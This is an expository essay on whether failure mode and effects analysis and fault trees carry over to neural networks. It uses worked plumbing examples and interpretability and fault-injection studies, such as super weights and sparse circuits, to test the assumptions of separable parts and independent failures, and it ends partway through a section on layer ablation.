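# FMEA and fault trees applied to neural networks: the assumptions of separable parts and independent failures

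## How FMEA and fault trees reason from parts to the whole

Safety engineers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault tree analysis to work out how a system can fail from the ways its parts can fail. In an FMEA, the analyst works up from the parts, taking one at a time, listing the ways it can fail, and tracing what each failure would do to the system. A fault tree starts with one unwanted event and works down through the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Both methods are routine in aviation, nuclear power and car making, and engineers have begun to apply them to products that contain a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on data. Whether the results mean the same thing for these products depends on each method's assumptions, which are easiest to see in a small plumbing system.

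Training courses and Wikipedia commonly trace FMEA to a US military procedure, MIL-P-1629, dated 9 November 1949. That date is plausible but unconfirmed, and the document is hard to find. In *History of FMEA*, on the Elsmar forum, Jimmy123 asked who had actually seen it. The cover of a later standard, the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), lists only standards of 1974 and 1977 as its predecessors, but this proves little because the 1974 standard may have replaced an older one. Risktec's *What is Failure Modes and Effects Analysis?*, an introduction for practitioners, puts the military origin in the 1950s.

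The origin of the fault tree is better documented. Bell Telephone Laboratories devised it to find out whether faults in the Minuteman nuclear missile's launch control system could cause an accidental launch. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan* reprints the relevant sections of the Bell study, dated 15 September 1962. Andrews and Tolo, in *Dynamic and Dependent Tree Theory (D2T2)*, credit the idea to Watson of Bell Laboratories. Ericson (1999) credits both H. Watson and A. Mearns and dates the start of the history to 1961.

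### One row of an FMEA

Take a cooling circuit with one valve and two pumps. Either pump can move enough water without the other, but all the water passes through the valve. The analyst first divides the circuit into parts, usually by function, and then fills in a worksheet. For each part it records the function, the failure modes (the distinguishable ways in which the part can fail to do what the system requires of it), the cause of each mode, its effect nearby and on the whole system, and the means by which someone would notice. One row for the valve might read:

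| Part | Function | Failure mode | Cause | Local effect | System effect | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve | Let cooling water through while the plant runs | Sticks shut | Corroded stem | No flow in the line | Loss of cooling | Low-flow alarm; monthly opening test |

The function column determines what counts as a failure. "Sticks shut" is a failure only because somebody decided beforehand that the valve should let water through. The same valve can also stick open, and that mode needs its own row because its effect is different. Cooling continues, but a repair crew cannot close off the line later.

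*Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a manual that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published for its staff and contractors, uses an example of two amplifiers in parallel to show how much the choice of failure mode matters. Each amplifier has a 0.001 chance of failing. If the system fails only when both amplifiers fail, and they fail independently, the chance of system failure is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. But only 90% of amplifier failures are open circuits, which the other amplifier can compensate for. Another 5% are short circuits, which bring down the whole system. The last 5% covers 28 other modes, which the analysts conservatively count as equally bad. Each amplifier therefore contributes 0.00005 from short circuits and 0.00005 from the other modes, which brings the total chance of a critical failure to 0.0002, two hundred times the first answer.

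If pump 1 stops, pump 2 carries on, so the analyst would enter "none" under system effect in the row for pump 1. Since the analyst fills in each row assuming that everything else works, the worksheet omits the case in which both pumps stop. Risktec says the method's particular limitation is that it handles one component at a time and misses the shared causes that disable several at once. In an extension called the double failure matrix, the analyst sets every failure against every other. For a fuel line with four valves, each of which can fail open or closed, the matrix already has eight rows and eight columns, and Vesely and colleagues think it feasible only for fairly simple systems.

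### A small fault tree

The fault tree gets at combinations from the other end. Its top event is the system failure that the analyst wants to explain, here the loss of cooling. Below it go the events that would bring it about directly, joined by a gate. An OR gate gives an output when at least one of its inputs occurs, and an AND gate only when all of them do. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, a guide for aircraft designers, has a simple rule for choosing between them. If an event would cause the next one up by itself, it goes under an OR gate; if not, the analyst works out what else is necessary and puts the whole set under an AND gate. The branches end in basic events, which the analyst does not break down any further. For the cooling circuit the tree has two gates:

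- Loss of cooling (OR)
  - Valve sticks shut (V)
  - Both pumps fail (AND)
    - Pump 1 fails (P1)
    - Pump 2 fails (P2)

In Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false statements, with + for OR and a dot for AND, the same tree is one line:

Loss of cooling = V + P1·P2

Each of the three parts either works or fails, so the circuit has eight possible states. Cooling is lost in five of them: the four in which the valve is stuck, and the one in which the valve works but neither pump runs. A cut set is any set of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. The failures of the valve and pump 1 form a cut set, but the valve failure is enough by itself. A cut set is minimal if removing any event from it leaves a set that no longer causes the top event. The circuit has two minimal cut sets, {V} and {P1, P2}. An FMEA would also have revealed {V}, which is a single point of failure, but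 not {P1, P2}.

In a tree this small, the minimal cut sets can be read off the drawing. In a large one, the same event may appear on several branches, and the drawing can be misleading. Suppose both pumps run off one power supply, S. Each pump now stops if it breaks down or if the supply fails, so the AND gate gives (P1 + S)·(P2 + S). Multiplying this out and removing redundant terms gives S + P1·P2. The power supply is therefore a single point of failure, even though it sits under an AND gate. Boeing's Minuteman plan contains a general proof that when branches with a common event meet at an AND gate, multiplying probabilities gate by gate without simplifying first gives a result that is too low.

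### From cut sets to a probability

Now give the valve a failure probability of 0.00001 and each pump 0.001, all for the same period of operation, and let the failures be independent, so that the probability of two together is the product of their separate probabilities. Then:

Both pumps fail: 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

Loss of cooling: 0.00001 + 0.000001 − (0.00001 × 0.000001) = 0.00001099999

The last term subtracts the case in which the valve sticks and both pumps fail, which would otherwise be counted twice. Without it the answer is 0.000011, too high by about one part in a million. Adding up the probabilities of the minimal cut sets and ignoring the overlaps is called the rare-event approximation. It never gives too low a probability, and safety engineers prefer to err on the high side. The exact formula adds and subtracts every possible overlap among the cut sets. Andrews and Tolo call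 it impractical for even moderately sized problems, so analysts use approximations. The rare-event approximation is accurate only when the probabilities are small. If the valve fails one time in five and each pump fails one time in two, the sum is 0.45 and the true value is 0.40.

The valve accounts for ten elevenths of the risk. Halving its failure probability would lower the total by 45%, while halving that of both pumps would lower it by about 7%. With only one pump, the probability of losing cooling would be about 0.00101, so adding the second reduces the calculated risk by a factor of about ninety. That reduction comes from multiplying the two pumps' failure probabilities, which is correct only if pump 2 still has a 0.001 chance of failing once pump 1 has failed.

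The cut sets also depend on the system being coherent, meaning that the failure of one more part can never restore correct operation. The household example with which the Bell engineers introduced the method contains an exception. A hot-water tank bursts (F) if its relief valve fails to open (A) and the heat stays on, which happens if the temperature sensor (B), the controller (C) or the gas valve (D) fails. So F = A·(B + C + D). The engineers point out that the tree assumes a working tap. A tap that failed open would let the water out and prevent the burst, so one fault would cancel the effect of two others.

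In such cases, Boeing's plan required analysts to assume that every function needed to pass a fault along was working, even though its failure might block the fault. This assumption is cautious, and it keeps the tree to AND and OR gates over failures. In a coherent tree, once all the events in a minimal cut set have happened, the system has failed, whatever else breaks. Likewise, if the system survives the failure of two parts together, it would survive the failure of either one alone. Without coherence, neither inference holds, and the analyst has to state for each combination of failures which parts must still be working.

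### Random and systematic failure

According to Boeing's guide for aircraft designers, the best source for a figure like the pump's 0.001 is the operating history of similar systems that use the same or similar components. The usual model gives a part a constant failure rate λ, so its probability of having failed by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. In the Bell study's example, a circuit that fails 250 times per billion hours and runs for 30,000 hours has a failure probability of 0.0075, or about 75 failures among 10,000 such circuits.

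This arithmetic applies to random failures, which arise at unpredictable times from physical causes such as wear and have a measurable rate. Boeing's ground rules for Minuteman explicitly required contractors to assume that failures occur at random, and to start from the system as designed, properly connected and properly operated. That starting point excludes mistakes in the design itself.

Failures that come from the design are systematic, meaning they recur whenever the same conditions recur. If the pumps' controllers have the wrong temperature limit, every pump of that model will shut down at that temperature, new or old. Replacing a pump with an identical one doesn't help, and an identical backup will shut down along with the main pump. Risktec gives the example of a sticking accelerator pedal, a single flaw that affected an estimated nine million Toyota cars built between 2004 and 2010.

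In practice, a failure rate measured in service usually mixes random and systematic failures. According to Boeing's guide, records from real operation usually include failures due to design deficiencies, poor workmanship and maintenance errors. But a systematic failure has no rate in the sense that wear does, because how often it appears depends on how often the triggering conditions occur. The badly programmed pump will fail more often in a hotter climate, even though the pump itself hasn't changed. Software fails only in this way, which is one reason some engineers keep it out of the numerical part of a fault tree.

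### What a trained network is

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, its weights, from a few thousand in small networks to many billions in large ones. It computes in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives from the layer before by its weights, adds them up and puts the sum through a simple fixed function; the last layer gives the result, for instance a probability that a camera image shows a pedestrian. Nobody writes the weights by hand. Training starts from random values, compares the network's outputs with the desired ones on a great many examples, and shifts all the weights slightly in whichever direction reduces the error, over and over. The designers choose the layers, the data and the measure of error, but they do not decide what any one unit is for. In that sense the result is a monolithic learned model: training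 adjusts the network as a whole, and its internal units have no separate specified functions. The buyer of a pump can compare it with a data sheet. There is no data sheet for the four-thousandth unit of the twelfth layer, and so it is unclear what it would mean for that unit to have failed. The errors of such a model are systematic as well. Weights do not wear out, and apart from any randomness that the designers add on purpose, the same network makes the same mistake each time it receives the same input. (The chips on which it runs can still fail at random.)

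### The assumptions behind the inference

The figure of 0.000011 rests on five assumptions. The cooling circuit meets them with little trouble, at least as a textbook exercise.

1. The system has separable parts. Vesely and colleagues define a system as "a deterministic entity comprising an interacting collection of discrete elements". They leave it to the analyst how finely to divide it, with the advice that for a failure probability the division should reach components for which failure data are obtainable.

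2. The analyst knows the path from the failure of a part to the failure of the system. In the cooling circuit the pipes show it: water that cannot pass the valve cannot reach the plant. Boeing's plan has contractors draw a functional flow diagram before they draw any tree, and the tree takes its logic from that diagram.

3. The analyst can complete the list of failure modes, or at least get far enough that the missing ones do not matter. This is generous even for hardware. Vesely and colleagues say that for a system of any complexity it is impossible to identify every component failure mode, singly and in combination, and they show what an omission can cost. Engineers duplicate the parts inside their chosen boundary and so bring events with a probability of 0.001 down to one in a million. Outside the boundary lie events with a probability of 0.0001 which nobody counted. The system is then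 a hundred times less safe than the calculation suggests.

4. Each basic event has a probability. For a pump this means a record of similar pumps in similar service, and some reason to expect the next period of use to resemble the last.

5. The basic events are independent, or the analyst has a model of how they depend on one another. Andrews and Tolo list common sources of dependence in ordinary engineering: a pump that takes over the load of a failed one and wears faster for it, one faulty maintenance job on several identical sensors, broken parts that queue for the same repair crew. Their remedy keeps the fault tree and moves the dependent events into small separate models, whose results go back into the calculation. For that, the analyst has to know which events depend on each other, and how.

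## What could count as a part of a neural network

The assumption of separable parts is easy to accept for a pump. A pump has a specified function, say delivering forty litres of water a second at a given pressure, and the rest of the plant affects it only through its interface (a pipe in, a pipe out and a power cable). An engineer can study its failures separately from the plant, on a test bench or in the records of other plants, because the specified function determines what counts as a failure and the interface determines which conditions the bench has to reproduce. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (Amer and Maul, 2019) sets similar requirements for a module. It defines modularity as the property of a system that can be divided into relatively independent, replicable and composable subsystems, and it lists easier location of errors among the benefits.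 The opposite is a monolithic system, which is a single tightly coupled structure.

A product that chains several separately trained models has joints of this kind between the models. Joints inside a single network are harder to find, and the wiring does not reveal them. Amer and Maul describe a standard score for a proposed division of a network into groups. It is the share of connections that fall inside the groups, minus the share expected if connections were placed at random while each unit kept the same number. Suppose every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, as is usual, and each of two groups gets half of each layer. Half the connections then fall inside the groups, but half would also be expected there by chance, so the score is zero. No other division of the two layers scores higher. If the network has parts, they must therefore lie in the values of the weights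 and in what the network does with them.

### Weights, neurons, heads and layers

The smallest candidate is the single weight. It has a simple interface, since it multiplies one number and passes the result on, but its purpose is harder to identify. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed. A second language model then wrote a short rule for those places, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". To count as good, a rule could cover no more than half of the text. Restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to undo at least three quarters of the damage, and restoring it only where the rule didn't apply could undo at most a quarter. The rule also had to keep its score on ten fresh samples. In Pythia-70m,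 a small ordinary language model, 0.4% of the sampled nonzero weights had such a rule. In a second ordinary model, 1.5% did. Even a good rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

A neuron combines many weights, so its function might be easier to recognise than a single weight's. But Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) report in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that neurons in ordinary language models activate in unpredictable patterns that match no concept a person would recognise. A neuron with a simple label may also have several functions. In a model designed to be easy to interpret, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found a neuron that responds mostly to numbers. It has nine nonzero input weights, and the rules for those weights distinguish one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, among other cases.

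Attention heads are larger candidates for parts. A transformer, the design behind current language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In its attention layers, each token draws information from earlier ones through several heads working in parallel, and each head weights the earlier tokens differently. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer with four layers of six heads. One head gives most of its attention, on average, to the token just before the current one, but other heads in the same layer do some of this work too. The researchers traced the behaviour to a pair of weight patterns that run across the heads. When they removed the pair's contribution, attention to recent tokens disappeared in every head where it had been at all strong. A worksheet with one row per head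 would therefore have put this function in the wrong place, most naturally by listing it under a single "previous-token head".

A whole layer has a clean interface, since it takes in one list of numbers and outputs another, but nobody specified what the output list should be. The only possible entry in the FMEA's function column would be "transform the list as the trained layer does", which makes every output correct by definition, including those that lead to a wrong answer. A model with four layers would also have four rows, each covering nearly everything the model can do.

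### Three features in two units

Superposition is one explanation for why a single neuron can have several functions. Gao and colleagues describe it as an ordinary dense network approximating a much larger, untangled network in which most connections are missing. The dense network would then represent more features than it has units, where a feature is some property of the input, such as "this text is inside quotation marks". Superposition is a hypothesis about large models, but the mechanism is easy to reproduce by hand.

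Take two units, A and B, and three features. Give each feature a direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

Feature 1: (1, 0)

Feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)

Feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

To store the features, the network multiplies each direction by the strength of its feature and adds up the results. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the strengths, unit A holds x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃ and unit B holds 0.87x₂ − 0.87x₃. To read a feature back, the next layer multiplies each unit's value by the matching coordinate of that feature's direction, adds the two products and sets the sum to zero if it is negative. The table gives the readouts for features 1, 2 and 3, in that order, with both units intact and with one stuck at zero.

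| Features present, at strength 1 | Both units intact | Unit A stuck at zero | Unit B stuck at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 | 0.5, 0, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Two units store three features perfectly if only one feature is present at a time. But an FMEA row for unit A is already awkward to write, because the effect of a failure depends on the input. If unit A is stuck at zero, feature 1 is lost and feature 2 is weakened when each occurs alone, but when the two occur together, the readout of feature 2 rises from 0.5 to 0.75. This last effect is an improvement, which fits poorly with the assumption of coherence. The last row is a worse problem for FMEA. When all three features are present, the system fails because the readout is empty, even though both units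 work exactly as trained.

How much this matters depends on how often the features occur together. If they almost never do, the scheme has a large benefit and little drawback, which may be why training arrives at something like it. The example also suggests that directions make better parts than units do. An analyst who knew all the directions could write one FMEA row for each feature.

### A test of whether a classifier comes apart

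In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) ask a more basic question, which is whether a given network divides into components at all. They consider classifiers, which assign each input to one of several classes, and look for one component per class. A division has to meet two main requirements.

The components, put back together, must agree with the original network near its decision boundaries, the places where a tiny change to the input changes the predicted class. Overall accuracy is too weak a check, because two classifiers can score equally well on a test set and still draw their boundaries in different places. Write ŷ(x) for the original prediction, ŷ′(x) for the prediction of the reassembled components, and N for the set of inputs within a small distance of a boundary. The requirement is then

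Pr[ŷ′(x) ≠ ŷ(x), given that x is in N] ≤ ε

The components must also differ from one another. The overlap between two components is the number of units used by both divided by the number used by at least one, and it may not exceed a limit γ. Without this rule, fourteen near-copies of the original network would count as a division into fourteen parts. Each component must also be substantially smaller than the original. Lee and colleagues set ε at 0.1 and γ at 0.5, and require each component to drop at least 30% of the units.

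The procedure starts with a full copy of the network for each class and turns it into a component that scores that class against the highest-scoring other class. To find inputs close to a boundary, it nudges an input until the predicted class flips, then repeatedly halves the distance between the two versions. It uses these inputs and the ordinary data to train a mask that switches off half the units and leaves the remaining weights unchanged. The reassembled classifier picks the class whose component gives the highest score. The final check uses the 20% of inputs on which the original network's top two scores are closest, because the distance to a boundary cannot be computed.

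They tried this on BERT-small, a small language model, with two classification tasks. DBPedia-14 has fourteen classes of encyclopaedia entries, and AG News has four classes of news items. For comparison, they also made components with existing pruning methods, which delete the less important pieces of a network. One of these methods, Wanda, ranks weights by their size and by how active their inputs are.

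| Task | Method | Disagreement (limit 0.1) | Largest overlap (limit 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia-14 | Trained masks, all units equal at the start | 0.0521 | 0.3629 |
| AG News | Trained masks, all units equal at the start | 0.2125 | 0.3950 |
| DBPedia-14 | Trained masks, large weights favoured at the start | 0.1272 | 0.9223 |
| DBPedia-14 | Wanda, deleting single weights | 0.0097 | 0.9940 |
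| DBPedia-14 | Wanda, deleting whole units | 0.3795 | 0.9885 |
| DBPedia-14 | Pruning by mutual information with the labels | 0.3491 | 0.8668 |

Only the first row passes. Its disagreement is at most 0.064, even after allowing for sampling error. Wanda on single weights preserves behaviour almost perfectly, but it does so by keeping nearly the same subnetwork for every class. Two image classifiers, ResNet-34 and DeiT-small, failed on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Lee and colleagues give verdicts for these two but no rates. They describe the same trade-off throughout, in which whatever brought the components closer to the original network's behaviour also made them overlap more.

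Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers store information about each class sparsely and separately, while vision models spread it out. The vision model DeiT-small is also a transformer, so the transformer design alone cannot explain the difference. The claim about language models rests on two tasks with the same small model, only one of which produced a pass. Lee and colleagues suggest that the four classes of AG News may each be too broad for a half-sized component to handle, but say the two tasks differ in too many other ways to tell.

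From a safety engineer's point of view, the pass is also weaker than it looks. If two components each keep half the units, an overlap of 0.36 means that about 53% of the units in one are also in the other. Two halves picked by tossing a coin for each unit would share about 50%, an overlap of 0.33, so the masks are about as distinct as random ones. The fact that the network still works after fourteen different cuts does not show that it has fourteen separate mechanisms. Even components with no units in common could fail together, because all fourteen receive the same text and got their weights from the same training run. A misleading phrase or a flaw in the training data can affect many of them at once, so there is no basis for multiplying their failure probabilities as in the pump example.

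Testing a component by itself can also be misleading. The worst of the fourteen components disagreed with the original on 51% of the inputs near the boundary and would have failed such a test. Yet the reassembled classifier disagreed on only 5%, because the other components' scores compensated. In a designed system, an engineer would call this redundancy and know its limits, but nobody designed it into this classifier.

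### Parts found after training

A part does not have to be a set of units, so the case for usable parts is stronger than these results suggest. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for directions like the ones in the two-unit example. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much wider network trained to express one layer's activations (the values the layer's units take for a given input) as a sum of a few features from a long list. Many of the features correspond to concepts people can name.

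However, the list of features changes from one training run to another. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data, varying only the random starting values. With a list of 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B, an openly available language model, different runs shared only 30% of the features. They advise treating the features as a practical way to divide up the activations, not as the list of features the model really uses. Most rows of an FMEA based on these features would therefore change if someone retrained the autoencoder.

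The results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) make the problem look smaller. The features that recur across runs carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next word, while the unstable ones have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. Even the unstable features can be partly reproducible, because different runs can find the same small subspace (the plane in the earlier example) and choose different directions within it. An analyst could therefore keep the stable features and treat each subspace as one part. Discarding the remaining features would be risky, because a small average effect on ordinary text is weak evidence about what happens when a rare trigger appears, and finding rare triggers is much of the purpose of a safety analysis.

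The features may capture only part of the model's behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a measurement on GPT-4 in which an autoencoder with 16 million features replaced a single layer. The model then predicted text only about as well as it had after a tenth of its training.

A transcoder imitates the calculation that a layer performs, again using a few features at a time. In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, used transcoders to draw attribution graphs of production language models. Each graph covers one prompt and shows how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. These graphs are about the closest thing in a network to the pipes of the cooling circuit. Gao and colleagues report that the graphs work for a variety of behaviours but do not fully explain the attention patterns. They also report that the general connections between features are so noisy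 that a clean graph has to be calculated separately for each prompt. A fault tree, by contrast, needs paths that hold for a whole period of operation.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether transcoders behave as separate parts in their small model. They replaced all four feedforward layers with transcoders and measured the rise in the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token. Transcoders trained on inputs from the original model raised the loss by as little as 0.18 when given such inputs. When each took its input from the transcoders before it, transcoders of the same kind raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5, which cuts the typical probability of the right token to about a twentieth or less. Transcoders trained on one another's output did better when used together, but did badly on inputs from the original model. These had learned to compensate for one another's errors, so testing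 one alone is a poor guide to how it behaves with the others.

Transcoders trained in the usual way, each to match its own layer, are the most repeatable parts in that study. The best-matching features from different runs had an average similarity of 0.81, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.61 for transcoders that write to several layers at once. But the researcher chooses the number of features. When Bushnaq and colleagues used eight times as many, 57% of the features in the smaller set had more than one counterpart in the larger set. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) lists such splitting as one reason why methods of this kind do not yet give a canonical way to divide a model.

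Parameter decomposition divides the weights instead of the activations. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) sought parts that researchers could study in relative isolation, and recovered known mechanisms in toy models. The 2026 study by Bushnaq and colleagues applied a successor method to the whole of the same small transformer language model, which has 67 million parameters. The method rewrites each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece detects one pattern in the incoming numbers and adds one pattern to the outgoing numbers. About 10,000 pieces are in use, and the model needs about 205 at any one token. Many have recognisable functions, and the researchers changed the model's predictions of emoticons by editing one piece by hand.

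The method also requires that switching off the other pieces, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged. In fault tree terms, no set of unneeded pieces may be a cut set for that input. This requirement is right, but the model meets it only in part. When the researchers weakened unneeded pieces at random, the model predicted text as well as the original model had after 27% of its training. With the needed pieces alone, it did as well as the original had after 8 to 12%. When they searched for harmful combinations, the output collapsed. A measure of the difference in predictions, which is zero when they are identical, reached 0.8 after 20 steps of search and 40 after 320. An FMEA would record "none" under system effect for each of those pieces, as it did for pump 1. With 10,000 pieces, there are about fifty million pairs to check, plus all the larger combinations.

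Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete robustness may be too much to demand, because a determined search can find exceedingly rare combinations that exploit faint interference in otherwise idle circuits. That is a fair answer to the concern that pieces drop out at random, but it does little to show that the list of needed pieces is complete, and they accept that the idle circuits are somewhat involved.

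A second run does not give the same pieces. The average similarity of the best matches is about 0.5 for the incoming and outgoing patterns taken separately and 0.28 for whole pieces, against 0.13 and 0.01 before any training. The number of pieces is more stable, staying between 6,500 and 7,000 on a stricter count whether the method may use half the standard number or four times as many. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, two teams could each write a sound worksheet and have few rows in common, and neither could look up how often its parts had failed elsewhere, as an engineer can with a pump's part number.

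### Parts built in by training

The most direct approach is to train a network that has parts. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced most weights to zero during training so that each unit has few connections. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They trained the models on Python code, then cut them down to the smallest circuit that could do each of twenty simple tasks. On average, these circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model with the same overall performance. One circuit, with twelve nodes and nine connections, decides whether a string should close with a single or a double quotation mark. One unit detects the opening mark, another records its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. The models could still do the tasks when everything outside the circuits was frozen at its average value, but performance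 fell sharply without the circuits.

The bracket-counting circuit comes closest to what an FMEA needs. The model determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and comparing the result with a threshold. From their knowledge of the parts and the path between them, Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket too few. Tests confirmed this failure mode in the model and in ordinary models of similar ability. The failure was systematic, because no part had broken.

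These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. They picked circuits that seemed simple and explained them by hand, spending about a working day on each. In harder tasks, concepts are still spread across units that also do other work, and the six channels at the core of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The main results compare sparse models with dense ones rather than comparing separate training runs, so they don't show whether a second run would produce the same circuits. The circuits also may not reflect what the model really does. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing units at their average is an imperfect test, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim cite a 2026 post by Drori titled *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable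 yet unfaithful*.

Single weights make better parts in sparse models too. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found robust rules for 15% of the sampled nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6% in a sparse model by Drori, compared with 1.5% in its dense counterpart. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects had robust rules. The true figures may be higher, because the rules could refer only to tokens and not to their meaning. In the sparse models, a weight's score hardly changed between text samples, but all the samples resembled the training text. The researchers did not test whether the rules hold when the input distribution changes.

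## What damaging one part shows, and what it misses

Each row of an FMEA covers the case where one part has failed and everything else works. Engineers can analyze the chips that store and run a neural network in exactly this way. The parts are memory cells, whose specified function is to hold the 0 or 1 last written to them. Radiation or electrical noise can flip that value, and the network may use the wrong number before the next write corrects the cell.

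### Flipping one bit

Fault injection means causing such an error on purpose and watching what happens. Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, do this in software for networks that classify images:

1. Run the intact network on an image and record the class with the highest score.
2. Choose a layer, a number stored there (a weight or an activation) and one of that number's 32 bits.
3. Flip the bit and run the network on the same image.
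4. Compare the two top classes. If they differ, the injection counts as a failure.
5. Repeat many times and divide the failures by the number of injections.

The effect of flipping a bit depends on the number stored as well as on which bit flips. In the usual 32-bit format, one bit holds the sign, eight hold the exponent and 23 hold the digits. Flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, but it turns 2 into 0. Flipping the lowest digit bit changes 0.5 by about 0.00000006. An activation also has a different value for each image, so the same fault may be harmless for one image and cause a serious error for another.

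Trying every case soon becomes impractical. ResNet8, a very small classifier, needs 9,437,184 injections for its activations alone, and DeiT-Base, a larger one, needs 232 million. Bires and colleagues take a sample instead. For each layer and bit position, they divide the stored values into ranges within which a flip does similar damage to the number. They then assign injections to each range in proportion to

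W × √(r(1 − r))

where W is the share of values in the range and r is a score from 0 to 1 for how severe a flip there is likely to be. The square root is largest when r is 0.5, so most of the effort goes to common ranges whose outcome is hard to guess. The final estimate weights each range's failure rate by W. If 90% of a layer's values lie where flips change the answer 1% of the time, and 10% lie where they change it 40% of the time, the layer's failure rate for that bit is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.049.

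On ResNet8, this took 34,934 injections and 28 minutes. The average errors against the exhaustive count stayed within the target of one percentage point. An earlier sampling method needed 740,354 injections and more than seven hours.

This is FMEA, and its assumptions almost hold. A cell can fail in only two ways, and the engineer doesn't have to deduce the path to the output because the second run computes it. Chip makers can also measure how often bits flip in service. Multiplying that rate by the failure rate from the injections gives a figure that can go in a fault tree, just as the pump's 0.001 can.

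Like a typical FMEA, the study also considers only one fault at a time, with exactly one bit wrong in each run. Real faults may flip several bits together, but Bires and colleagues leave those out because modelling them requires detailed knowledge of the chip. The study is also limited by step 4, which defines "failure" as a difference from the intact network. If the intact network mistakes a cat for a dog, a flip that leaves the mistake in place counts as harmless, while one that corrects it counts as a failure.

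### Single weights that disable a language model

A low average failure rate can hide a few parts that the whole system depends on. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, reported that setting a single weight to zero can destroy a language model's ability to produce text. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, rose by three orders of magnitude. According to Apple's summary of its researchers' work, removing one such "super weight" was enough in Llama-7B, while removing thousands of other unusually large weights, including some larger than the super weight, made little difference.

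Apple's explanation is that the super weight, in an early layer, produces one enormous activation that later layers pass on unchanged, whatever the prompt. The net effect is to lower the probability of stopwords, common words that carry little meaning, which would otherwise crowd out all other words.

*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) repeated the test on five models, using published super weight positions. ARC-Easy, in the last column, is a set of multiple-choice science questions on which guessing scores about 25%.

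| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity before and after | ARC-Easy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09, 47,951 | 60.6%, 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59, 42,024 | 73.3%, 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48, 3,543 | 81.9%, 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08, infinite | 80.3%, 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44, infinite | 80.8%, 25.1% |

The OLMo-7B row shows that a test can understate a serious failure, which matters for the FMEA's detection column. Anyone who monitored that model with multiple-choice questions would see a 13-point drop and might not realise that it could no longer write.

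In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights they found and saw no effect. They conclude that the phenomenon is not universal, but their test can't show this because they chose the weights by size alone, which is a poor guide to which weights matter. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, provide better evidence. In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a company blog post, Wesel (2025) reports a small test in which he used activation spikes to find candidate weights in several such models. Only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherently when he zeroed them. Its three super weights lie in subnetworks that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) had already identified as pivotal.

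A super weight is a single point of failure, and damaging one part at a time is the right way to find it. Engineers can then protect it, for instance by keeping a second copy. But they have to look for it specifically, because a plain random sample of 80,000 of OLMo-1B's 1.28 billion parameters would have about one chance in 16,000 of including any particular one. Such a sample could give an accurate estimate of the failure rate and still leave the super weight off the worksheet.

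### When later layers compensate

Small effects are harder to interpret than large ones. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a seven-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 prompts that asked for facts. They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with the output it produced on other prompts, and they measured the layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the predicted word, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how far that score falls when the layer is ablated and the later layers recompute their outputs.

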